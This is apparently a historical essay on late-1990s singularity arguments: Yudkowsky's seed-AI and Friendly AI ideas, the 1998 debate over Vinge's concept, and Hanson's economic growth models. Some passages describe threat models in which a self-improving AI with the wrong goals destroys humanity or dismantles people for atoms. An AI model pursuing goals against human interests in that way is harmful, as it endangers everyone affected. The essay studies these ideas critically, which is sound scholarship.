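Delays that faster thinking cannot shorten are a more serious problem for the infinity. Suppose that *r* is 1, as Yudkowsky assumed, but that building each new generation of chips takes an extra three months. The doublings then take 2.25 years, 1.25 years, nine months, and so on, never falling below three months. Growth in computing power eventually becomes roughly exponential, with a doubling about every three months, eight times as fast as before. Computing power never becomes infinite, so this would be a threshold without a singularity in the mathematical sense.

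### From faster to smarter

In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky gave a different reason for believing in the singularity. He thought he could bring it about himself, though perhaps others could too. He wrote that with as much computing power as a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could build an intelligence with more than human scientific abilities within five years, and the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. With much less computing power it might take ten years, but he thought a substantial fraction of the existing internet would probably be enough, so humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996".

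Others could check his assumptions about chips against the industry's record, as Hanson had tried to do, but not his teenage confidence in a design he had not built. Events could not easily refute that confidence either, because he never received funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

The reasoning behind the design is in "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long technical essay, and in a companion piece. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, was replying to Max More, who had no doubt that people would achieve human-level AI but did not see why drastically superhuman AI should immediately follow. Yudkowsky thought this the best objection that anyone had raised. He considered a "seed AI", a program that begins below human level and improves itself by rewriting its own code, and described it with three quantities:

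- Power is the computing power that the program has available. In the short run it is fixed, and Moore's law raises it only over months.
- Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power.
- Intelligence is the ability that results, including the ability to improve the program's efficiency.

A more intelligent program can make its own code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. Whether this continues depends on how much each gain adds. Suppose every point of intelligence gained leads to improvements worth another 0.8 points. An initial gain of one point then grows to a total of five points and stops, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If every point leads to at least one more, the process continues. He called the level where this begins the "Transcend Point". Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and the 1996 exchange with Hanson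 had both left this ratio open, but Yudkowsky now made it the centre of the argument. The process no longer needed faster chips to start.

Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to come before AI reached human level, when a program might be able to tune its existing code but not design new abilities for itself. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could improve its own rules but not program itself for new fields. He guessed that once a seed AI understood program architecture, it would "go all the way".

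He argued that by the time such a program had every human ability, it would be well beyond human, because it would combine those abilities with the strengths of a computer. He imagined Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue built into his mind, wondering how to place a queen and pausing for a fraction of a second while a million moves were examined. The program would also have what he called a "codic cortex", a faculty that perceived code as directly as the human visual cortex perceives shapes. He compared human programmers, who lack one, to people learning geometry without being able to see.

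Yudkowsky also argued More's side, noting that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that there is a universal bottleneck at that level. His own "Algernon's Law", which he had put on the web together with "Staring", seemed to support this. It held that any simple enhancement of the human mind must be a net evolutionary disadvantage, or evolution would already have made it. Yudkowsky answered that genes and the growth of nerve cells wire people's brains, without any use of their intelligence. The similarity of human minds is therefore little evidence about a mind that can redesign itself. This answer removes a reason to expect a halt at human level, but it gives no reason to doubt a halt at another level. He seems to have recognised this, as he wrote twice that More could be right, and his subtitle was "A Series of Educated Guesses".

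Hardware still mattered in this model. If the first seed AI was so badly written that it needed a hundred times a brain's computing power, it might improve very suddenly, because it would have an enormous surplus once it learned to write itself as efficiently as a brain. A well-written one running on a tenth of a brain's power could get stuck at human level for years, through two or three further doublings of the hardware. Yudkowsky thought such a delay could last ten years at most.

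By March 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the word "singularity" for the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting failure of prediction. In a letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, he gave this as the word's real meaning and corrected an article that had defined it by the rush of technological change. He said that he and others had only "half-seriously" speculated about growth to infinity. People had then confused this with any graph that happened to reach infinity, such as one of world population, which has nothing to do with enhanced intelligence. He sorted out the competing meanings more systematically in 2007.

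### From a forecast to a target date

Yudkowsky changed his dates as often as his arguments. In November 1996 he had given a stranger the date 2025, but the version of "Staring" that Hanson quoted had computers reaching human equivalence around 2035, and a later version gave 2021. In October 1997 Yudkowsky proposed 2008, using what he called his oddest method yet. He said the estimated date had moved from 2035 to 2020 between 1980 and 1995, a year earlier for every year that passed. If this continued, the estimated date would match the current year in about 2008. Finney replied that in his experience the singularity always stayed 20 to 30 years away, and asked for evidence that anyone in 1980 had predicted 2035. Hans Moravec's estimates had moved later, from the mid-1980s to the 2020s.

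Early in 2001 Yudkowsky explained why his predicted dates for the singularity had become earlier. Nanotechnology had progressed much faster than he expected. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, and even a spreadsheet would need massively parallel hardware on processors that slow, so he concluded that much of the brain's apparent power only makes up for its slowness. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the lower estimate alone brings the date forward by 15 to 20 years. His other reason was unrelated to evidence. He used to ask how ridiculous it was to expect a pension, and now he asked how soon he had to do something if he wanted to do it before the singularity. An early date is sensible for that question, because planning around a later one risks leaving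 too little time.

Yudkowsky was also losing interest in forecasting. After the calculation that ended in 2021, the later version of "Staring" adds that he would personally like to do it sooner. He wrote elsewhere that he did not "project" a date but had a "target date", which he wanted to be 2005. In June 1999 he described this as the whole difference between futurists and Singularitarians: "the futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals". A target is harder to test than a prediction. The lack of a singularity by the end of 2005 showed that nobody had built a seed AI by then, but not whether one would have worked.

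People had questioned the goal from the beginning. In *Interim purpose*, Yudkowsky (1996) forwarded a letter from a reader, Tim Freeman, who disagreed that reaching the singularity as soon as possible should be anyone's interim goal. By September 1998 Yudkowsky was no longer sure that humanity would survive it. He still wanted to go ahead, because he thought some generation would eventually face a choice between the singularity and extinction, and he saw no point in delaying it. He wrote that his commitment was much the same whether the chance of a good outcome was 0% or 90%. When den Otter, a list member, objected that people couldn't rely on surviving, Yudkowsky answered that they couldn't assume a 90% chance but could act as if they had one, because the world was too unstable to stay as it was.

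This would be a good argument if waiting left the odds of survival unchanged. But if ten more years of preparation raised them from 50% to 60%, and the chance of some other disaster in those years was 2%, waiting would be the better choice by a wide margin. Yudkowsky thought the other risks were much larger than that, and he based his plans for the next two years on that belief.

### The list, the plan and the institute

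The Singularitarian mailing list was the first organised result. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced it to the Extropians on 5 April and said it would open on 11 April. The attached charter gives the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th", but the month is probably a slip, because 11 March was a Thursday and 11 April was a Sunday.

The charter lists three common complaints about the Extropians' list: its members rarely discussed what to do now, they lacked the resources to do it, and too many of their messages were poor. Yudkowsky approved every member of the new list himself. He hoped to attract internet tycoons, AI researchers and science-fiction writers. He thought Singularitarians had more brains than money, so he was willing to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Members could post an article, somebody could respond, and the author could reply once. To continue the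 argument, members had to return to the Extropians' list or wait at least a week and write a counter-article.

These rules dealt with the problem of endless arguments on the Extropians' list, but they also kept out most criticism of the project. The charter excluded ethics, philosophy and the question of whether a future was desirable in principle. Members could cite an ethical principle only briefly, either to oppose an immediate action or to suggest that the principle was worth popularising.

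On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky made public a much longer document, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which he announced in *SITE* (2000). He called it an "interventionist timeline" because it described how to change the future and did not try to predict it. The goal was a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He set these dates as deadlines for getting ahead of nanotechnology, which he thought could wipe out the human race if armies used it in war, and warned that they were not the most likely dates. He would be overjoyed to have until 2020, but did not think anyone could count on it.

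Under Yudkowsky's plan, volunteers would develop an open-source AI architecture, as they had developed the Linux operating system. Companies would use it to find errors in software, and the money they saved would pay for an AI industry. That industry would improve the tools until a small team could write the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers. A non-profit institute would supply the funding, which Yudkowsky hoped to get from Silicon Valley millionaires. If nanotechnology came first, survival stations in space would preserve the species until somebody could try again.

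He also planned how to win people over. He thought newcomers should meet the ideas in stages, so that the most shocking did not come first, but for a quick effect he recommended asking what happens when computing speed doubles every two years and computer-based AIs are doing the research. He had told Hanson that this halving argument was not a technical argument, and he used it again in his letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. He kept the curve as an introduction for outsiders after he had stopped relying on it himself. Readers who saw only the introduction could easily have concluded that the case for a singularity depended on Moore's law.

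The plan's premise about nanotechnology was wrong. As of 2026, nobody has built the self-reproducing assemblers Yudkowsky feared, so the race that justified the deadlines did not take place. He had reason to be careful, since a threat that large may deserve a response even when it is unlikely. But he used the danger to justify hurrying another technology he also believed might kill everyone.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Natasha Vita-More, another Extropian, asked whether the Institute would study the coming singularity and how to deal with it, or practise a belief system. Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." The Institute soon abandoned much of its original plan. By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added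 a note saying that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that a private team would design the seed AI without publishing the code, because he now thought the work would take fewer resources.

### From ethical superintelligence to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky deliberately said little in the plan about what the seed AI should want. It would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". He had believed since 1996 that "the Powers will be ethical", using Vinge's name for superintelligences in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He reasoned that if there is a truth about what is right, a much greater mind should be better at finding it, as it would be at finding truths in physics. People didn't know the meaning of life, so he thought they could give the machine only an interim goal until it worked out the real one.

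At first he took this to mean that the Powers would preserve him and make him one of them. In September 1998 he was still sure that they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". They might do so for efficiency, without regarding people as a threat. He was prepared to accept this, because humanity would have died giving birth to something greater.

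He also considered that the machine might find that no goal has any value. In *Singularity Analysis* he gave this a moderate probability and supposed that the superintelligence would then become inactive. He did not let the possibility affect his plans, because if nothing has value, no choice is better than any other. On this reasoning, a designer never has to choose the machine's values, because the machine will find the right ones if they exist, and the choice doesn't matter if they don't.

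The reasoning overlooks the possibility that there is no moral truth every sufficiently intelligent mind has to obey, but people still care a great deal about what happens to them. A machine in that world would have no reason to shut down and no moral truth to correct its goals, so it would keep pursuing them. In a comment for the same 1998 debate, Nick Bostrom had argued that a superintelligence would not adopt a "worthy" goal merely because it was intelligent, and that somebody could just as well build one to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible.

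By 2001 Yudkowsky had changed his approach, and that year the Singularity Institute published his book-length proposal *Creating Friendly AI*. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, which carries an announcement from Yudkowsky, lists "Friendly AI (goal architectures for benevolence)" among the subjects that the Singularity Institute analysed. Yudkowsky now held that the makers of an AI should deliberately design it to be benevolent, and the Singularity Institute had begun to urge others working on AI to adopt this idea.

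The main argument for doing so, as Yudkowsky later put it, is that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep its original motivations, because it has to judge every proposed change by its current goals. A machine that wants only to prove theorems, for example, would judge it bad to rewrite itself to care about people as well, because it can predict that it would then spend some of its time on people and prove fewer theorems. Greater intelligence would help it predict this more accurately, but would not give it a reason to choose differently. If this argument is right, the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine the future of everything that comes from Earth.

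According to the argument, self-improving minds tend to keep their goals, though this applies best to a mind that can predict the effects of changing itself. A clumsy early version might change its goals by accident, but the new goals would be no more likely to be kind. The argument is compatible with the existence of moral truth, but a machine might know what is right without having the goal of doing it, so Yudkowsky could no longer assume that knowing would be enough.

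Yudkowsky's earlier case for haste lost much of its force once he stopped believing that every superintelligence would end up with the right values. Under that belief, all that mattered was building one before nanotechnology destroyed the world. But if the outcome depended on the design, a team that finished first and gave its AI the wrong goals could cause the very disaster it was trying to prevent. The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* shows how easily haste and concern about design could coexist. It mentions predictions of a "hard take off" as early as 2005 to 2010, and proposes that by 2040 at the latest a computer could try all possible code until it found a Friendly AI. If the only way to recognise one is to run each candidate and see what it does, the search may well come to a powerful unfriendly program first.

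## The 1998 debate over whether the singularity could be measured

By September 1998 Robin Hanson had been arguing with other Extropians about the singularity for nearly two years. He wanted them all to discuss the same claim, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vernor Vinge's concept. He told the Extropians' list that he had picked one author's version to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". Thirteen people commented and Vinge answered each of them, then anyone could join the discussion on the list from 6 to 20 September.

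Most of the thirteen commenters were regulars on the list, such as Max More, Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin also contributed. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* also lists invitations to I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, none of whom contributed comments. Without Varian and De Long, Hanson had to supply most of the economics himself.

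### Three claims under one word

Bostrom pointed out that people were using "the singularity" for at least three different things:

- Verticality: technological development becomes extremely fast at some point.
- Superintelligence: people create artificial minds with more than human intelligence.
- Unpredictability: beyond some point nobody can foresee anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

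Bostrom thought Vinge believed that progress would become extremely fast (Verticality), that superintelligence would arrive (Superintelligence), and that the future would become hard to predict (Unpredictability), but he couldn't tell which of these claims belonged to the definition of the singularity. If the first two came true but people could still predict a good deal, would Vinge have been wrong about the singularity, or would there have been no singularity? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question. It still matters for measurement, because each claim needs different evidence. A curve can show Verticality once somebody names the quantity to plot. Superintelligence requires tests of what a machine can do, and Unpredictability requires comparing forecasts with what later happened.

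Sandberg had also found three senses of "singularity", which Damien Broderick passed on in his comment. In the Transcension, people become unknowable and more than human. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which people today can't understand much of what happens. The Inflexion Point is the steepest part of an S-shaped curve of progress, and the Extropians had preferred this sense in their FAQ. A long slowdown in technology would confirm that the world had passed the Inflexion Point but count against Verticality.

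Several commentators objected to the word "singularity". Benford, who was also a physicist, wrote that a simple "resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular, meaning that in practice some friction always stops a quantity from becoming infinite. Peter McCluskey thought the word's mathematical associations led people who already expected an apocalypse to imagine a sudden jump when they should imagine an S-curve. Vinge agreed with both. He called the suggestion of infinity probably the greatest weakness of the name, and said he had only meant a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it. He gave the same explanation in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005).

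Vinge then reduced his claim to two points. If technical progress continued for another few years, the creation of superhuman intelligence was plausible. If such intelligence existed, it would produce progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He didn't specify a speed in either point. He still expected great speed, but now described Bostrom's Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

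### Which rate would rise

Hanson thought that speed was the central issue. On 7 September Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that technology might produce superhuman minds and an unimaginable world within a billion years. Vinge was claiming that the minds would come within a few decades and transform the world within a few years after that. By Hanson's reading, Vinge's argument from evolution amounted to saying that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do. He asked which measure of progress this referred to. If it meant the growth of the world's economic output, the usual measure among economists, history offered two objections:

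1. Growth had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster than before.
2. Computer processors had become far faster over the past century, but growth had not sped up much.

The first objection shows that growth can accelerate without faster thinking, but leaves open whether faster thinking would also accelerate growth. The second objection is more serious because processors did speed up and the expected effect did not appear.

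In the exchange preserved by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney replied that there was presumably a "threshold effect", so primitive simulation tools might make no significant difference to progress even if powerful ones would transform it. He suggested comparing the total computing power of the world's machines with that of its brains. In an invented example, brains contribute 1,000 units and computers contribute one, but the computers' contribution doubles every two years. After ten years the total has grown by about 3%, too little for anyone to notice in economic statistics. After 20 years it has doubled, and after 30 it is more than 30 times what it was. Processors could therefore get faster for a century and still have little visible effect on economic growth shortly before computers began to matter a great deal.

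Hanson allowed that this might be a plausible way to think about growth. But once computers dominated the total, it would double about every two years, more than seven times as fast as the world economy, which was then doubling every 15 years. He wasn't sure that this was fast enough to be Vinge's scenario. Finney's reply protects the threshold claim from Hanson's second objection, but for the same reason, the historical record can't support the claim. Finney's comparison did imply a rough date for a test, since he expected computers to overtake brains within a few decades.

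Finney also doubted that economic growth was the right measure. Laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could adopt them, and he thought the strain between people pushing forward and people hanging back could turn violent. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice. When Hanson defined explosive growth as sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy, Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know or care about that.

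Damien Sullivan gave the best reason for distrusting the economic measure. He argued that companies were already superhuman intelligences in a sense, because they made things such as the Boeing 747 that no single person fully understood. If people linked their brains directly, human individuality might dissolve while an economist observed "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". Output figures could miss the change that mattered most to the people involved. But those who rejected output as a measure offered no alternative that anyone could look up, so their claims about speed were hard to check.

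### Quantities about to peak

The AI researcher Alexander Chislenko suspected that computing was only the latest in a series of trends to fascinate people. They had first looked at world population, which for a time followed a hyperbolic curve. When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, then expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed. He thought people pay most attention to a quantity just before it peaks, because its growth is most exciting then, and all of history seems to have been leading up to it. He wrote that projecting a trend without analysing its mechanism was only a mental exercise, like the one he had once done with his son to work out how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

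Chislenko also doubted that raw computing power would be enough. If people could already model the mind of a small insect, he argued, and had machines a million times more powerful 40 years later, they would get only "a lot of very fast insects". Going further would take better design methods.

Vinge agreed that people pay too much attention to whatever is improving fastest. Still, he thought computing deserved special attention because of its plausible connection with superhuman intelligence, not because of the excitement around it. If there were no such connection, he added, people would find other enthusiasms, but progress would be narrower.

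This is a fair answer to the charge of following fashion, because building more power stations or rockets was never a plausible way to make a mind. The argument then depends on the connection between computing and intelligence. Chislenko used the example of insects to question that connection, and neither man could have settled the matter with a graph of processor speeds.

### More's Surge

Max More doubted that human-level machines would quickly lead to much greater ones, and he found it even harder to believe that superintelligence would transform the world in hours, days or weeks. A superhuman mind would need money and other people's cooperation to achieve anything. It would have to wait for the results of experiments and work mostly at the pace of the slower organisations around it. As evidence, he noted that companies had used computers for decades, but productivity had seemed to improve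 only in the last few years, as they reorganised their work around the machines. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which progress accelerated impressively but stayed continuous even if superintelligence appeared suddenly.

Vinge thought that institutions would put up less resistance. In his reply to Sandberg's comment on how technology spreads, he predicted that new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested heavily in old ones. He also told Benford that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people left behind. If he was right about that, the slowness of human companies would no longer limit the pace of change.

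The two men disagreed mainly about how long superhuman minds would have to work through human organisations. More's history of office computers is good evidence about the early period, when people still run the organisations and decide what to buy, but much weaker evidence about machines that could run a company themselves. More also wrote that one or a few superintelligences would not accelerate the economy much, and that the effect depended on how many there were. A large number is easier to reach than it sounds, because anyone with enough hardware can copy a program.

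The Surge is also hard to tell apart from the gradual version of Vinge's view. Vinge hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer, although he expected a very fast one. More gave no upper limit on the rate of growth in a Surge, and Vinge gave no lower limit for a singularity, so a world economy that doubled every two years could have fit either description.

### Whether the future would be unknowable

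In his earlier writing, Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson thought this treated intelligence as a single scale on which no creature can comprehend another much higher up. He argued that the important division is between minds that can handle abstract ideas and minds that can't. Goldfish fail to understand people because they apparently don't understand anything abstractly. Humans have language and general reasoning, so somebody could explain even an unfamiliar kind of mind to them. Hanson thought the future would get gradually harder to predict with distance, as it always has, with no point beyond which prediction becomes impossible.

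Finney questioned the insect side of the analogy. He wrote that insects may not understand anything, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that helps them deal with people surprisingly well. Butterflies avoid large animals, so they escape some of the people who want to catch them, and lice and cockroaches do well around people. People might predict superhuman minds in the same limited way, without following their thoughts.

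Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, asked what "unpredictable" meant. Prediction rarely requires certainty. Before the 1996 presidential election, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could give that outcome a very high probability. An unpredictable future in Vinge's sense would have to be one in which no outcome deserved more confidence than any other. Nielsen argued that physics and mathematics already exclude some outcomes. Relativity almost certainly rules out signals faster than light. Quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states, which physicists noticed only in 1982, although it follows from principles they had known since the 1920s. More theory could therefore reveal further limits on what a superintelligence could do, without anyone having to build one. Nielsen admitted that such limits were perhaps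 not the interesting ones, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics or economics.

Bostrom thought people might predict some of that too, if they knew what the first superintelligences wanted. They would have great power to shape the world, so it would tend towards whatever arrangement their values favoured most. He imagined a fairly small number of such end states and called the idea the "track hypothesis". He also noticed that believing in Unpredictability would undermine any attempt to make the singularity go well, because if nobody could know anything about the consequences, there would be no reason to choose one design over another.

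Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view had seemed increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's but have extraordinarily good intuition. Most of what goes on in a human mind is also unconscious, so people could imagine such a mind by extrapolating from their own. Vinge kept only the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and harder to understand.

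The critics won this part of the argument. They had given several examples of what people could say about a world with superhuman minds, and with his milder wording, Vinge no longer needed to deny them. Hanson accepted this wording almost at once. The new claim was more believable, but it was no easier to measure because Vinge did not provide a scale of understandability.

### Murphy's Counterpoint

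Vinge remarked that most people he met doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. Few of the commentators shared this doubt, so he argued for it himself in his reply to More. He asked readers to imagine that it was 2050, that nothing had happened, and that they had to write an essay explaining why this had been obvious all along. He thought the most likely explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", his name for the rule that software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. He was still using this rule in 2003.

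In this scenario engineers keep trying to build larger systems, which keep failing. The Y2K problem, in which old programs might misread the year 2000, would be the first famous example. Vinge called his rule "a bungle" as stated, because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software. Hardware engineers could count operations per second, but nobody had a comparable unit for what a program achieves.

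Vinge suggested watching how programmers worked. If programming remained "software engineering", with deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If builders of very powerful machines turned to biological methods that did not guarantee a particular result, the world was probably heading for the singularity, and 10 or 15 years later the most powerful systems might be best described in terms borrowed from animals. Neural networks fit this fairly well, since the engineers who train them often can't say exactly how the trained network works. Image-recognition networks made their breakthrough in 2012, within Vinge's period. The shift in methods was a good indicator of the Counterpoint's failure, though by itself it couldn't show how far the new methods would go.

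During the open discussion, Vinge ranked the possibilities as he saw them on 15 September. He thought a very hard takeoff, in a system made of many small connected processors, was the most likely. The second most likely was that there would be no singularity, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. Two gentler routes tied for third: people amplifying their own intelligence, and humanity and its machines growing together into a kind of superorganism. He called the exercise "really foolish" and gave no probabilities, so nobody could tell how much more likely he thought the first possibility was than the second.

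### Hanson's complaint

Hanson gave up half an hour later, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a concept and analysis specific enough to discuss, but Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast things would change afterwards. Hanson complained that these were not part of the concept and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

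This was somewhat unfair. Vinge had given reasons for expecting rapid change, mainly the analogy with evolution, and had repeated them when Bostrom and More asked. But an analogy between natural selection and human thought doesn't show how much faster the next stage would be, and Vinge never proposed a figure. Yudkowsky had partly agreed with Hanson. In a message Hanson quoted, he called Vinge's view correct but "too abstract to be analyzed for correctness or flaws", and he wanted to replace it with a specific model. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's model relied on unusual assumptions and could hardly represent what Vinge had meant.

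Moravec later tried to turn Vinge's argument into equations. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes several versions, in which X is the world's knowledge and t is time. Two of them differ only by a square:

dX/dt = (1 + log X)·X

dX/dt = (1 + (log X)²)·X

If X starts at 1, the first equation gives extremely fast growth that never becomes infinite, while the second goes to infinity when t is about 1.57. Yet at t = 1 the first has reached 5.6 and the second only 4.7, so the process that will soon become infinite is still slightly lower. Choosing between such equations requires knowing how discoveries help to produce further discoveries, and none of the debaters knew this.

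### Conditions for an economic singularity

Hanson had a clearer idea than Vinge of what a measurable singularity would look like, because he had been working on one. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what it would take for the economy to grow extremely fast. His answer depends on how much of the world's capital people use to make more capital. For people with ordinary attitudes to risk, the annual rate of return on investment comes out as

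r = (p − n)/(1 − s)

Here *p* is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3% a year, *n* is population growth, then 1.4%, and *s* is the savings rate divided by the fraction of an investment's benefit that the investor keeps. Hanson estimated that *s* was 68% in 1995, which gives a return of 5%. The return would be 16% if *s* were 90%, and 160% if *s* were 99%. Growth therefore stays slow over most of the range and becomes explosive only as *s* nears 100%.

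Hanson estimated that *s* had risen from 34% in 1825 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. Extrapolating this trend, he found that *s* would approach 100% around 2150. He distrusted this kind of extrapolation in others, and his own used only four data points, the earliest of them from two countries. He acknowledged that he knew little about the fraction of benefits that investors keep, which could change the result.

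He was more confident about what a single invention would have to do to bring the date forward. It would have to raise the return on the worst investment that anybody still makes, so it would have to improve nearly every kind of capital. Improving one kind usually just moves the bottleneck. Even if power stations produced electricity for almost nothing, he argued, consumers would still have to pay for delivery, which made up most of the price. In June 1998 he found it hard to see how any one technology could do this.

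### A history in three speeds

At about the same time, Hanson was looking for a pattern in long-run economic growth. On 5 June he announced his first result to the list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998). He reported that the economy seemed to have passed through a series of growth modes, each with its own constant rate, and that within the next 50 years or so it might enter another, with a doubling time between one month and four years. He dated the first version of the full paper 11 September, in the middle of the debate.

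For that paper, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most came from De Long, who had calculated ancient output from ancient population on the assumption that people then lived close to subsistence. Hanson fitted three exponential curves, joined by a formula that allows each transition to be sudden or gradual:

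| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each growth mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next increase were as large, the world economy would start doubling every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson treated the growth of the largest animal brains as an even earlier mode and estimated that the change might come between 2067 and 2120. He also tried an assumption about timing under which it should have come by 1996.

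This version of the singularity has a threshold but no infinity, and it doesn't require a mind that people can't understand. By this standard, singularities already happened when people took up farming and when they built factories. Hanson kept Bostrom's Verticality and left out the other two claims. The result surprised him. On 27 September, he explained that he had never denied there would be a singularity, but had said only that its supporters hadn't made clear what it was or argued for it coherently. He thought his own growth curve was the strongest case he had heard for something like it. When he revised the paper in March 2000, he announced it to the list under the heading *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*.

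Even the strongest case was fragile, because its forecast depended on the choice of curve. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well as the version he preferred, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. Under the sum, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. The two curves' forecasts differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Hanson tested both by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version predicted 22-fold.

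Hanson's preferred version has since proved wrong again. Under the formula, when one mode overtakes another, the economy grows at the average of their two rates. For 2020 that is about 5.5% a year, or a doubling every 12 or 13 years. The world economy grew at only about 3% a year around that time, apart from the pandemic slump and recovery. Hanson had warned that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates, because when he used data up to 1900, the estimated date of the transition to industry came out 40 years later.

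By the final version of December 2000, Hanson said that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. He was less hesitant in 2008, when he wrote *Economics Of The Singularity* for engineers in IEEE Spectrum. According to the extract in Econlib (2008), he wrote that a transition like the last two would make growth 60 to 250 times as fast, so that the economy doubled every week to month. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* adopted his measure. It argues that smart machines matter because they get useful things done, so the growth rate of the world economy can measure a singularity, whether the improvement comes from AI or from smarter people.

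Economists and forecasters still argue about the data. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes Hanson's paper as the main attempt to find out whether history points to a faster mode of growth. But in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had fitted a long-run growth model wrote that the figures were so bad that elaborate mathematics might give no more insight than a conversation. For most of the two million years, there are only rough guesses of how many people were alive.

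Sandberg also raised a problem that better data wouldn't solve. Fitting a curve to past growth assumes that the singularity will result from a large process already under way. Good's intelligence explosion would start with a machine that doesn't exist yet, so Sandberg concluded that historical growth figures probably could neither support it nor count against it. For the same reason, Hanson's two objections of 7 September were good but limited. They applied to a general law linking progress to processor speed, and even if that law is false, a machine able to design better machines could still change everything.

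### Growth with machine workers

Hanson needed a mechanism. On 27 September he suggested that growth was limited by how fast the number of workers could increase, and that AIs or uploaded minds would remove this limit because people could manufacture such workers. Three days later he announced a formal model of the idea in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998).

The simplest version of the model, which Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derives from a standard theory of growth, comes down to one formula for the annual growth of the economy:

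growth = (A + αH + γC)/(1 − β − γ)

*A* is the rate at which general technology improves, 1% a year in his example, and *H* is the rate at which the human population grows, 1.5%. *C* is the rate at which computers become cheaper, about 35% if their price halves every two years. The Greek letters measure how much human labour (α = 0.25), ordinary capital (β = 0.5) and computers (γ = 0.02) contribute to production. With these values, the economy grows by 2.07%/0.48, or 4.3% a year, and doubles every 16 years.

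If computers become cheap enough for employers to use them in place of people, labour's 0.25 moves from the human term to the computer term, so α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27. Growth becomes 10.4%/0.23, or 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. The price of computers falls along the same curve as before, but it now affects more than a quarter of production instead of a fiftieth. Crossing the threshold therefore changes the growth of the whole economy even though computers improve no faster, much as Finney had suggested in his reply.

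Wages would eventually fall as fast as computer prices, because employers would not pay a person more than the cost of a machine that could do the same job. People who owned a constant share of the world's capital could still become much richer. If customers insisted on human service for some jobs, so that α fell only to 0.05, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

In a more realistic version of Hanson's model, computers take over one kind of job after another, so "there is no special date when machine intelligence is 'invented'". This agrees with More's expectation that change would be continuous. The model is less reassuring when technology improves with experience, so that growth feeds back on itself. Reducing the human contribution from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating instead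 of settling at a steady rate. An observer watching the share of work done by people could easily overlook a change of one percentage point. Hanson regarded these results as less conservative and relied on the version without the feedback.

Three months earlier he had doubted that any single technology could speed up the whole economy. Machine labour could, because nearly all production uses labour. His model assumed that somebody would learn to make machines able to do people's work, which was the hard part, and that their price would then keep falling as hardware prices did. It also assumed that factories could produce new machines immediately, and it included nothing like More's slow institutions. But critics could now say which of its numbers they thought were wrong.

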